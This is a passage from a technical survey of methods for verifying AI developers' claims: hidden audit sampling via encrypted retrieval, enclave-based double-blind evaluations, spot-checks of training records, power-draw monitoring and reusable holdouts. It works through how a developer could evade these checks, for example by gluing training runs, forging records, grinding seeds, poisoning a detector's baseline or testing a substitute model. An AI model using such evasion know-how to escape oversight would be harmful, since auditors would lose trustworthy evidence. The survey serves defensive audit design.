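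PIR can use encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose the table holds the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the evaluator wants the third. The evaluator encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 separately and sends them to the developer. The developer multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results, which gives 1×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 1, still encrypted. Only the evaluator can decrypt this result or the numbers it sent, and the developer does the same work on all four answers, so the developer can't tell which one the evaluator wanted.

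R²esPIR uses a version called VeriSimplePIR, which de Castro and Lee published in 2024. The developer first commits to the table by sending a digest of it. The evaluator can later check that every reply came from that table, so the developer can't change an answer once retrieval begins. The encryption relies on a lattice problem, not on elliptic curves.

Retrieval is fast. With a table of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, each query takes 1.1 milliseconds and transfers 8.2 kibibytes. A query takes 0.12 seconds with a one-gibibyte table, which might hold long text answers, and 3.6 seconds with an eight-gibibyte table. These times exclude the initial setup and running the model on the whole pool, which for a large language model would probably require the most computation.

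As Godinot and colleagues describe the protocol, the evaluator can learn answers outside its sample, although they say it cannot. VeriSimplePIR arranges the answers in rows and columns, and the evaluator sends encrypted numbers that select a column. The reply contains that entire column, encrypted under the evaluator's key. In a table with 1,000 rows, the evaluator could therefore read 1,000 entries with one query. This does not help the developer cheat, but it may make the developer less willing to take part.

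The protocol also leaves the draw to the evaluator, so outsiders can't tell whether the sample was random. To fix this, the evaluator could compute the sample from a committed secret and a beacon value published after step 2, and reveal the secret once it has fetched all the answers.

### How much harder manipulation becomes

Godinot and colleagues estimated the benefit using three datasets: 30,000 credit-card customers, 6,172 criminal defendants assessed by the COMPAS risk tool, and HateDay, a collection of 81,000 Twitter posts. They trained a model on each dataset and measured the model's demographic parity gap. They then calculated how many answers a developer would have to alter to hide half the gap, both when the developer can see the sample and when R²esPIR conceals it. Each sample is half the pool, and the calculation for R²esPIR assumes the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of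 passing.

| Dataset and attribute | True gap (points) | Pool | Answers altered, sample visible | Answers altered, sample hidden | Caught by 50 canaries, visible | Caught by 50 canaries, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 2.8 | 13,500 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, education | 4.4 | 13,500 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.9 | 13,500 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
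| Credit, age | 2.7 | 13,500 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 2,778 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 2,778 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 | 36,450 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of altered answers quadruples and the detection rate often nearly doubles, but these results come from formulas rather than simulated attacks. The formula for hidden samples, the paper's Theorem 1, gives a number of alterations that is *sufficient* to pass with a chosen probability. Proving that manipulation becomes harder would require showing how many alterations are *necessary*.

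The number in the theorem is (d − ε + γ) × N_min, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the pool. The term γ is a safety margin in case the sample has a larger gap than the pool. It equals √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min), where δ is the chance of failure the developer accepts. This margin comes from a bound that holds for any data, so it is usually much larger than a developer needs.

In all seven cases, γ is larger than the permitted gap ε, so removing the whole gap would still not satisfy the theorem's condition. The paper notes that this happens for "some configurations" and assumes that the developer removes the whole gap in those cases. This assumption alone accounts for the higher detection rates, because the developer closes twice as much of the gap as when it can see the sample and so alters twice the share of answers.

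A developer who calculated how many answers it needed to alter would alter fewer. For race in the COMPAS data, altering about 94 answers, rather than 156, would give an 80 per cent chance of passing, according to a standard normal approximation. Fifty canaries would then catch the developer about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when the developer can see the sample.

Hiding the sample helps more when the sample is a small part of the pool, because chance then matters more. Suppose the evaluator draws 400 questions from 2,000, with two groups of equal size. The permitted gap is 25 points, which is wide enough for the theorem to apply, and the true gap is 26.

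| What the developer does | Altered answers | Share altered | Caught by 5 canaries | Caught by 50 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the sample and is certain to pass | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 2% | 18% |
| Can't see it and accepts a 50% chance of failing | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 18% |
| Can't see it and accepts a 5% chance of failing | about 83 of 2,000 | 4.2% | 16% | 82% |
| The same, but using the theorem's margin | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | 37% | 99% |

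R²esPIR therefore prevents the easiest manipulation, in which the developer alters two answers and is sure to pass. But a developer willing to accept a 50% chance of failing alters the same share of answers as before, and the canaries are no more likely to catch it. So how well the protocol deters cheating depends heavily on the penalty for failing.

The same chance variation in sampling affects honest developers. With a permitted gap of five points, a developer whose model had no gap in the pool would fail an audit of 400 questions about a quarter of the time. A larger sample would protect honest developers but would also reduce the margin a dishonest one needs.

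The developer also knows the pool, so it can prepare good answers for those questions and leave its service unchanged for everyone else. Only canaries taken from the public interface connect the audit to what users get. Godinot and colleagues mention an alternative that needs no pool: the model computes its answers directly from encrypted questions. But this requires at least one encrypted calculation for every layer of the network, whereas PIR requires only one per answer. Developers also often have to modify the model to make the alternative work.

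### Comparing the answers with private knowledge

An evaluator can also judge whether a developer's answers are plausible by comparing them with correct answers it has collected independently. In the setting that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study, the evaluator still fails a developer whose answers show too large a gap, and it also becomes suspicious if too many answers differ from the correct ones.

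The evaluator must keep the labels private, because a developer that knew them could look for a set of answers that is both fair and close enough to the labels to pass both tests. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that such a set always exists under their two main assumptions. The first is that an honest developer's answers never differ from the labels by more than the threshold, and the second is that at least one fair set of answers is within that threshold of the labels. The second is reasonable, because otherwise the evaluator could condemn every developer without asking a question.

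The first assumption is more doubtful. If the labels come from past decisions that favoured men, a developer that has corrected this bias will disagree with many of the labels, and the evaluator may accuse it of dishonesty because its model is fair. If the labels show no gap, the test cannot detect the manipulation that the paper considers, in which the developer makes the smallest change that closes the gap.

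Between these extremes, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give a formula for the detection rate, but one of its terms has the wrong sign. With 400 questions, and labels whose distance from perfect fairness is a tenth of the threshold, the printed formula gives a probability of about 117 per cent, and the corrected one gives 74 per cent. The corrected figure still depends on treating every set of answers within the threshold as equally likely to be the developer's true one, because the evaluator has no information about which are more plausible.

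In the paper's experiments, models used US census records to predict whether people had jobs, and photographs of celebrities to predict traits such as whether the person was smiling. The simulated developers altered only their answers to the audit questions, using four standard methods for making models fairer. They could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, and nearly all of the methods could remove the model's whole gap.

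The evaluator then set its threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model available and asked between 100 and 5,000 questions. For smiling, the gap a developer could hide shrank towards zero as the evaluator asked more questions. In the other three cases shown, a developer could still hide some of the gap however many questions the evaluator asked.

Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models rarely disagree with the labels and the evaluator can set a strict threshold. Harder tasks need a looser threshold, which leaves room for cheating. If the threshold is 15 per cent disagreement and the developer's model errs on 10 per cent of questions, the developer can change 20 of 400 answers from right to wrong without exceeding it. In a balanced audit, that is enough to hide a gap of ten percentage points. Private labels therefore suit questions with clear answers, and work much less well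 for judgements such as whether a reply is harmful.

### Letting the developer do most of the testing

In the protocols of Couteau and colleagues, the developer does most of the testing and the evaluator rechecks a small part. These protocols are *interactive proofs of proximity*, in which a verifier with few resources questions an untrusted prover, here the developer, to decide whether a claim is approximately true. Let g be the difference between the smallest error in the claimed score that the verifier must reject and the largest error that the parties tolerate.

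Suppose a developer marks answers to 10,000 questions and reports that 90 per cent are correct, when only 85 per cent are. At least 500 of the marks must be false. An evaluator that rechecks 59 randomly chosen marks has a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. It would need about 738 answers, by Hoeffding's bound, to estimate the score within five points without the developer's help. Detecting an error of 2.5 points takes about twice as many rechecks (119), but an independent estimate within 2.5 points takes four times as many answers (about 2,950).

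These numbers follow a general pattern in which the developer runs about 1/g² evaluations and the evaluator runs about 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

The protocols do not require the developer to send every mark. Suppose a developer claims that its model got seven of eight questions right, when it got five. The developer must first say how many of the seven were in each half of the list. The evaluator picks a half at random, the developer splits that half's total in the same way, and this continues until one question remains, which the evaluator checks. The claimed total is two too high, and however the developer divides the excess, each run has at least a 2/8 chance of ending at a question with a false mark, so repeated runs are likely to detect the false claim.

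This works only if the developer can't predict which half the evaluator will pick. It could otherwise give true totals for the halves on the evaluator's path and put the false ones elsewhere. The protocol therefore needs two kinds of randomness:

- A *public seed* selects the questions once the model is final, and everyone may know it from then on.
- *Fresh challenges* select what the evaluator checks. They must stay secret until the developer has sent the marks or totals that they test.

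If an evaluator derived its 59 rechecks from the public seed, the developer could work out which questions would be rechecked, mark those honestly and falsify the rest. When the developer sends all its marks at once, it can commit to them first, and the evaluator can then use a later beacon value to select the rechecks. Outsiders could also verify that selection.

Because the seed is public, the developer evaluates the questions once, and many evaluators can then each check the developer's claims with about 1/g evaluations of their own. This saving requires a public program to generate the questions. If the questions come from real users, each evaluator must still collect about 1/g² of them itself, although it needs to evaluate only about 1/g.

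When humans grade the answers, the developer's graders and the evaluator's may disagree in good faith. Couteau and colleagues show that the method still works if g is more than twice the average disagreement. If the two sides disagree on 2 per cent of answers, for example, g must be more than four points. At five points, the paper's formula implies about 25 times as many rechecks as with perfect agreement, ignoring constant factors.

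The proof assumes a fixed model that the evaluator can query for its rechecks, which is a more serious difficulty for live evaluation. If the queries go through the developer's interface, the developer can recognise the questions, because it knows the whole list, and return answers that support its false marks. Interactive proofs reduce the number of answers that the evaluator must obtain from the true model, but the evaluator must still prevent the developer from changing those answers.

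### Double-blind evaluation in an enclave

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that hid the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluators. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) name four partners: Singapore's AI Safety Institute; AVERI, which evaluates AI systems; MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks; and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software.

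The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI tested it on prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark, covering hazards such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 rehearsal in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

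The pilot ran in a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer designed so that even the operator cannot read its contents. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip also uses a permanent secret from its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software loaded in the enclave. This signed statement, called an *attestation*, lets outsiders confirm that a genuine chip is running the software they expect. When they request an attestation, they include a fresh random value so that nobody can reuse an old one.

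The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation before they upload anything. The developer then sends its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator sends its questions and testing code. Either can hide parts of its code that contain trade secrets. Software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. After both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the results only to the recipients they agreed on.

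According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses. If that protection holds, Google's staff never learn the questions, so they can't adjust particular answers or add the questions to later training data. The evaluator can therefore reuse the questions.

The pilot did not fully achieve this protection. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that removing Google's proprietary functions from the code would have been too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confine it to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also cannot build identical copies of the operating system's files from the published source, because the build process uses private signing keys. They have to rely on hash values that Google publishes.

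The pilot also lacked a separation of roles that an enclave normally provides. In principle, the operator of the computers would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to defeat an enclave's protection. In the pilot, Google developed the model, ran the cloud service, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. There is no evidence that Google misused this position, but an evaluator that doubts its honesty would need an independent party to verify the attestation, and preferably a different cloud provider.

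Scaling up may also be difficult, because the enclave used a single Nvidia H100 processor and larger models would need many connected ones. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 per cent and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

Even a flawless enclave would show only how the model inside it behaved. Trask and colleagues describe no check that the tested weights (the numbers that make up the model) were the ones Google serves to the public. The attestation covers the enclave's software, but the weights are loaded afterwards as data. A developer could therefore upload a version specially trained to be more cautious, and the evaluator would receive valid results for a model that the public doesn't use.

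To close this gap, the enclave could hash the weights and include the hash in its signed results. The developer's public servers would then also have to run in enclaves and attest to the same hash. A simpler check would put the same harmless questions to the model in the enclave and, through ordinary accounts, to the public service, and compare how often each kind of answer occurs. This could expose a crude substitution, but might miss a version that differs only on dangerous requests. Public services may also add hidden instructions and filters that change a model's answers, so the evaluator should ask for the test to include them.

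## Spot-checking records of training and deployment

Testing a finished model doesn't reveal what data the developer trained it on, or whether last month's users got their answers from the same model. For that, an evaluator needs the developer's records and a way to tell whether they are true. Repeating all the recorded work would cost as much as doing it the first time, so most schemes check a sample:

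1. The developer saves records as it works and publishes a hash of each.
2. Once the records can no longer change, a random value selects some of them.
3. The evaluator repeats the selected pieces of work and compares the results with the records.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) outlines how an evaluator could spot-check training records for large models. The developer saves its code, the sequence of training data and regular snapshots of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The evaluator receives only hashes of these records. Parts of the training are later rerun on a separate cluster that has no permanent storage and no connection to the outside world, so the evaluator never sees the data or the weights.

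As in any draw from a committed pool, the developer must publish its hashes before the random value is known. Suppose a developer has trained a model on forbidden data and wants to present a false record of 1,000 segments, each leading from one checkpoint to the next. If it knew which 50 segments the evaluator would repeat, it could invent a starting checkpoint for each, train from there on permitted data, and fill the rest of the record with made-up numbers. Unless the last segment was among the 50, every check would pass, and the forgery would take a twentieth of the compute of an honest run. A developer that has to publish its hashes first must get all 1,000 segments right or hope that the draw misses the false ones. It also has less time to build a forgery if it must publish each hash as it saves the checkpoint.

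### AFTUNE's blocks

AFTUNE, a system Jin and colleagues built for customers of cloud fine-tuning services, divides the work more finely. In each training step, a batch of examples passes forward through the model's layers, and corrections called gradients pass back. A block in AFTUNE covers a few consecutive layers during a few consecutive steps. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and training it on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps. Blocks of four layers by eight steps divide this run into an 8-by-16 grid of 128 blocks.

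For each block, the provider saves and hashes only the values that pass between groups of layers at each step, and the weights and the optimiser's internal state at the start and end of each group of steps. Anyone with these can recompute what happened inside the block. When the customer selects a block, a secure enclave on the provider's side loads it, checks the saved values against the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results. The enclave in the experiments had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for the training state of the whole model but enough for one block.

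The check relies on hashes that the provider computed, but neighbouring blocks share their edges, so the provider can't report one output for a block and a different input for the next. The chain starts from the customer's own data, which the provider doesn't control, and a hash of the base model published before the contract, which the provider can no longer change. However, a false block that the customer never checks becomes the accepted starting point for its neighbours, and they will pass.

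For the Llama run, recording lengthened training from 62.8 to 76.1 seconds, or 21 per cent, and used 146 gigabytes of storage. At that rate, a run with 100,000 examples would need about seven terabytes. The overhead rises to 33 per cent with AdamW, which is more commonly used for language models than the optimiser in the main experiments. Checking one block takes 48 seconds in the enclave, after up to 15 seconds of preparation. Checking a 5 per cent sample, or seven blocks, one after another would therefore take about seven minutes, compared with just over one minute for the training. Several enclaves can share the work.

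Jin and colleagues calculate these detection rates for the Llama run:

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Alters 20% of the weights at one step | 30% | 51.4% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

The reported 97.8 per cent chance of catching poisoned data seems to assume a larger sample than 10 per cent of the input blocks. The run has only 16 input blocks, and the poisoned examples could fit into two of them. Checking two of the 16 would then find a poisoned block 24 per cent of the time. Checking 13 of the 16 would find one 97.5 per cent of the time, but 13 is about 10 per cent of all 128 blocks in the run, not of the input blocks.

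AFTUNE can check a deployed model's answers in the same way, treating each request as one step. For Llama, with four layers per block, this slows each answer by 4 per cent and requires storing 0.84 megabytes. The customer draws the sample privately, so outsiders can't check the draw unless it uses a beacon value published after the last hash.

### Fixing the starting weights and the data order

Repeating segments shows that each checkpoint follows from the one before, but not that the record is the model's true history, because a developer might construct a second history that ends at the same weights. The developer could claim that the starting weights were random when they were already close to the final ones. It could also craft training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, or reorder genuine examples to the same effect.

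Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took these choices away from the developer by computing the seed of the training run from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ x),

where d₁ to dₐ are the training examples and x is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. Public algorithms turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. To craft an example that pushes the weights towards a target, the developer has to know what the weights will be when the model reaches that example. But adding the example changes s, which reshuffles the data and changes the starting weights, so the calculation no longer applies.

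The evaluator must then confirm that the developer used this order. Choi and colleagues found that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just been trained on. They trained GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, the model's memory of the data from each 1,000-step segment was strongest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The evaluator can look for this pattern using 1 per cent of the examples, and Choi and colleagues report that their new tests take 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

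Honest developers can change the number x to repeat an experiment with different seeds, but a dishonest developer can also use it to try about 4.3 billion seeds. Testing how each seed affects the finished model would take far too much compute, but other effects take little compute to test. For example, the scheme allows the developer to hold out the last examples in the order for validation. If it holds out 1 per cent, a developer that wants to avoid training on a particular document needs only about 100 attempts to find a seed that leaves it out. A beacon value published after the developer has committed to the data would remove this choice of seed.

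### Proving every step

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, which uses public randomness in this way. The developer commits to each training example, sorts the commitments by value and publishes the list. After that, a public random value sets the training order, which stops the developer from using the order to plant hidden behaviour in the model. The paper also describes a version without a beacon that uses the root of a hash tree over the data as the random value. This version allows grinding again, because a developer can change one salt to get a different root.

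In ZKAudit, the developer gives a zero-knowledge proof for every training step rather than a sample, so no altered step goes unchecked, and nobody else sees the data or the weights. The evaluator can then ask for proof of other facts, such as that the training set contains nothing too similar to a copyright holder's picture. Proving this for 1,020 photographs of flowers cost $108.

This confidentiality requires a lot of computation. For MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, though anyone can check the proof in 10 milliseconds. Such speeds are far too slow for large language models. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes of extra work to prove a single token, or word fragment, from a model with 13 billion parameters.

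ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture. It also doesn't detect poisoned data, because a proof of correct training on bad data is still valid. Its proof system relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, so a developer who could break it could prove false statements.

### Sampling decisions made for real customers

A developer can train a fair model, prove that it is fair, and then use another one for its customers. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, address this for models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The company first commits to a model and proves in zero knowledge that it treats two groups of people similarly on a calibration dataset. Each customer then takes part in a short exchange:

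1. The customer and the company jointly generate random bits r, which supply any randomness the model needs.
2. The customer sends a signed query q.
3. The company returns a signed decision o.
4. The customer sends the evaluator the hash H(q ‖ r ‖ o).

Because the customer supplies the hash, the company can't change the query or the decision later. The evaluator learns neither, and in a dispute the signatures show who is lying. The exchange takes about a quarter of a second.

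At the audit, the company commits to all its records and proves that the gap between the two groups' approval rates is within the limit. The records could still be falsified, so the evaluator samples ν records from each group. For each sampled record, the company proves that the decision came from the certified model and that the record matches the customer's hash.

Sampling the same number of records from both groups makes falsified records in the smaller one easier to catch. If 1,000 of 100,000 customers belong to a minority, a uniform sample of 2,000 would include only about 20 of them, and falsifying 50 minority records would shift that group's approval rate by five percentage points. But the evaluator isn't supposed to know who belongs to which group. The company therefore states only the size of each group, and the evaluator replies with a random ordering of the numbers from 1 to that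 size. The company applies the ordering to its committed records, selects the first ν, and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly.

To misstate the gap by ε, the company has to shift at least one group's approval rate by ε/2, and so must falsify at least that share of the group's records. The chance of catching it is therefore at least

P = 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

With 1,000 checks per group, a company that misstates the gap by one percentage point has at most a 0.7 per cent chance of escaping detection. Franzese and colleagues give a figure of about five in a billion for this case, but that corresponds to the 3,800 checks per group used in their experiments. Those 7,600 checks across both groups took about 83 minutes on a laptop for a simple model.

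The method suits large services because the required sample hardly depends on the size of the pool. But it covers only customers who send in their hashes, and it assumes those customers are real. A company could invent customers and give them decisions that close the gap, and all of those records would pass. As with AFTUNE, the evaluator supplies the randomness, so outsiders would need orderings derived from a beacon value.

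### What re-execution misses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that uniform sampling works badly against a forgery with very few false steps. One example is "gluing", in which a developer joins the beginning of one training run to the end of another. If the second run used forbidden data early on, the combined record leaves that part out but still ends at the real model, and every segment except the join is genuine. An auditor who repeats 50 of 1,000 segments, chosen at random, has a 5 per cent chance of including the join.

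Baker and colleagues instead recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the weights jumped at the join, and the model had not memorized the data that supposedly came before the join. Inserting artificial checkpoints to smooth the jump didn't help, because those checkpoints had not memorized their own data. A developer that adds a modest amount of undeclared data to a few segments can still escape detection. Repeating the right segment would expose the addition, but the tests may not reveal which segment to repeat.

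Rerunning a segment of training can reproduce the recorded result exactly even when the record is false. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. An evaluator who ran the same code on the same data would get the same weights, so the evaluator also has to examine what the code does.

Even honest work may not give exactly the same results when rerun, because different chips round numbers differently and the same chip can vary from run to run. The evaluator must either control this variation or allow for it, and a cheat may be able to keep a manipulation small enough to fall within the allowance. Jin and colleagues found that when Llama and other models answered queries in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the normal discrepancies were often as large as those caused by a manipulation that changes the answer. Switching to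 32-bit numbers reduced the discrepancies by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Training was less of a problem, because altering the weights enough to plant a backdoor produced changes far larger than the rounding errors.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. This data doesn't exist until training is under way, so nobody can compute a seed from it beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest making a run's outputs depend on values that the evaluator supplies during the run, which would at least prove that the developer had not prepared the outputs earlier.

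### Computing work that nobody declared

Re-execution can't reveal a second training job that the developer ran on the same chips and left out of the record. Auditors can look for such jobs by comparing a data centre's declared work with its electricity use.

Power readings alone are a poor measure of the amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can use less energy for its declared work and use the energy it saves for hidden work, and the total will look like honest but inefficient computing. In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case bound on hidden work was 116 per cent of the machine's full capacity in the declared format. The bound can exceed 100 per cent because hidden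 work may use a faster format. It combines extremes that may not occur together, but one schedule the researchers constructed hid 41 per cent.

Re-execution tightens the bound because it shows how much energy the declared work needs. Together with other restrictions on the operator, it lowered the bound to 5.9 per cent. The power meter can't show whether the declared work took place. Kimpson and colleagues assume that it did, but random re-execution can test this assumption.

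A finer measurement can also reveal the type of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a probe clamped to a chip's power supply recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering queries. Software that had learned only these permitted patterns flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows with prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It detected all 188 training episodes hidden among ordinary queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test covered a single chip and a small model, and the disguises were not designed to fool this detector.

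The operator can also sabotage the method by training while the evaluator records the permitted patterns. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold kept the detector from catching one kind of hidden training and caused no false alarms. Undisguised training still set off the alarm, so a simple test of the detector would not have exposed the sabotage. Kimpson therefore advises evaluators to supervise the recording and to test the detector with training that closely resembles permitted work.

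## Reusing a hidden pool of tests

Evaluators want to test every new model in a way that allows comparison with the last. Good questions take a long time to write, so an evaluator usually keeps a hidden pool and draws from it repeatedly. This leaks some information even when each draw is fair. A developer can log the questions that pass through its interface, and anyone can train on questions that the evaluator discloses to prove the pool is sound. Even if every question stays secret, the scores reveal something about the answers.

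Suppose the organizers of a contest hide the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions but tell contestants how many they got right. A contestant who changes one answer at a time and watches the score can work out every answer in 1,000 entries. Even without knowing the subject, a contestant can score above 50 per cent by submitting 100 sets of random answers, reversing every answer in the sets that score below 50 per cent, and taking a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will score about 60 per cent, or 69 per cent with 400 sets, but the contestant would still get only half of any new questions right.

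A daily limit on entries only slows this down. The *Competition Rules* of one AI contest allow each team ten entries a day, so 400 entries would take 40 days. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* scored entries against unreleased data, returned a result for each one, and ran for three months.

### Making each score reveal less

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the *reusable holdout*, a hidden dataset that people can consult many times before its scores become misleading. When a developer asks for a score, the evaluator compares the model's results on the hidden dataset with its results on a public dataset from the same source. If they roughly agree, the evaluator returns the public score, which the developer could have calculated itself. If they differ noticeably, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. The evaluator also adds noise to the comparison,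 so no single hidden question has much influence on the reply. After a fixed number of disagreements, the evaluator needs fresh data.

In the same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the *Ladder* for contest leaderboards. It shows a contestant a new, rounded score only if the entry beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the old score stays. With 1,000 questions and a margin of five points, fewer than one random entry in a thousand would beat a previous best of 50 per cent, so contestants would get almost no information for the majority vote. The drawback is that a contestant who makes a real improvement of three points won't find out.

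Both methods protect a fixed set of questions, but they don't stop a developer from learning what kinds of questions the evaluator asks and training for those at the expense of everything else.

### How secrecy can reward breadth

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, model this problem as a game. The evaluator and the developer each know only some of the tasks that matter, and not necessarily the same ones. A task may be a single question or a whole benchmark. The game has three steps:

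1. The evaluator announces how it will select tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer, who knows these rules but not the outcome of any draw, chooses a model.
3. The evaluator makes the draw and publishes the score.

Society wants the model with the highest average score over all tasks, weighted by importance, but the developer wants only a high score in the evaluation.

If an evaluator can test only five of ten equally important tasks and publishes which five, the developer has no reason to work on the others. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best model for society if it leaves out any task. This is a worst-case result, because the proof adds an untested task that outweighs all the tested ones together. A fixed test can still work well if skills carry over from the tested tasks to the rest.

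Now suppose the evaluator keeps its five tasks secret and scores the model on one of them, drawn at random. The developer's best strategy is to maximise its average score over the tasks the evaluator might have, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. If it considers eight of the ten equally likely, it will prepare for all eight, including at least three that the evaluator cannot test.

How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

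4B·TV(μ, π),

where μ is the importance of each task, π is the weight that the developer's beliefs give it, and B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task. TV, the *total variation distance*, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π.

In the example, μ is 0.1 for every task, while π is 0.125 for eight tasks and 0 for the other two. The differences add up to 8 × 0.025 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, so TV is 0.2. If scores run from 0 to 100, the bound is 80 points. This bound is very loose, partly because the proof would also work with 2B. A direct calculation gives a loss of at most 20 points, compared with 50 if the evaluator had published its five tasks.

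### Steady scores leak more

A score based on one task depends heavily on which task the evaluator draws. If it draws k of its N tasks and averages the results, the variance of the score is

(σ²/k) × (N − k)/(N − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across the N tasks. Drawing more tasks gives a steadier score but also tells the developer more. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with beliefs that match society's priorities, sees every drawn task afterwards, and adjusts its beliefs about what the evaluator will ask next. After t rounds, the bound on society's loss is

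4B·kt / (kt + |F|),

where |F| is the number of tasks that exist. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once kt is more than a third of |F|.

The table assumes that the evaluator has 500 of the 1,000 tasks, scores range from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation between tasks is 20 points.

| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | Bound after 1 round | Bound after 12 rounds | Uninformative from |
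|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 0.4 points | 4.7 points | round 334 |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 4.0 points | 43 points | round 34 |
| 50 | 2.7 points | 19 points | none | round 7 |

These are worst cases. If the evaluator's pool matched society's priorities, the developer could learn everything about it and still build the right model. The harm comes from bias in the pool, such as too many questions in English.

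The figures also assume that the developer updates its beliefs slowly. In the proof, the developer's initial beliefs have the weight of |F| observations (1,000 in the table), but in the theorem as printed they have the weight of only one. With a weight of one, the bound would be uninformative after a single task.

An evaluator can make a developer's knowledge of its pool go out of date by finding gaps in the pool and adding tasks to fill them. If a tenth of the pool's weight shifts to new tasks each round, most of what the developer learned more than ten rounds ago is out of date. At 10 tasks per round, the developer would have about 100 useful observations at any time, and the bound in the table would level off at 36 points. Truong and colleagues conclude that the loss can eventually vanish. But their proof guarantees this only if the evaluator spreads its additions across all tasks in proportion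 to their importance, and an evaluator who could do that would already know what its pool lacked.

### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues tested the model on data from MMLU-Pro, a public multiple-choice test. They fitted a statistical model to the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions, using eight underlying skills to explain which answers were right or wrong. They then used this statistical model to build a universe of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only four of the skills, which limited it to 90 tasks.

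Hidden draws led the simulated developer to a nearly ideal model if it knew about all eight skills and could practise on enough tasks. Published tasks never did, however many there were. Over 200 rounds of hidden draws, the loss kept growing if the evaluator added no tasks to its pool, and it grew faster the more tasks the evaluator drew each round. If the evaluator added tasks, the loss peaked and then fell. The total loss over 200 rounds varied by a factor of about 90 or more, and was highest when the evaluator drew many tasks and rarely added any. Truong and colleagues observe that many benchmarks do this by default.

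The experiment is *semisynthetic*, meaning the answers came from real AI systems but no developer trained anything. The simulated developer divides a fixed budget among the eight skills, so it can improve one only by neglecting another. Real developers can often raise many scores at once by making a model more capable in general, in which case specialisation would do less harm than in the simulation.

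The paper's formula for the best number of tasks per round was also unreliable. It gave about 10 when 3 worked best, and about 12 when 34 worked best, although in the second case a wide range of numbers worked almost as well.

### What the evaluator has to rely on

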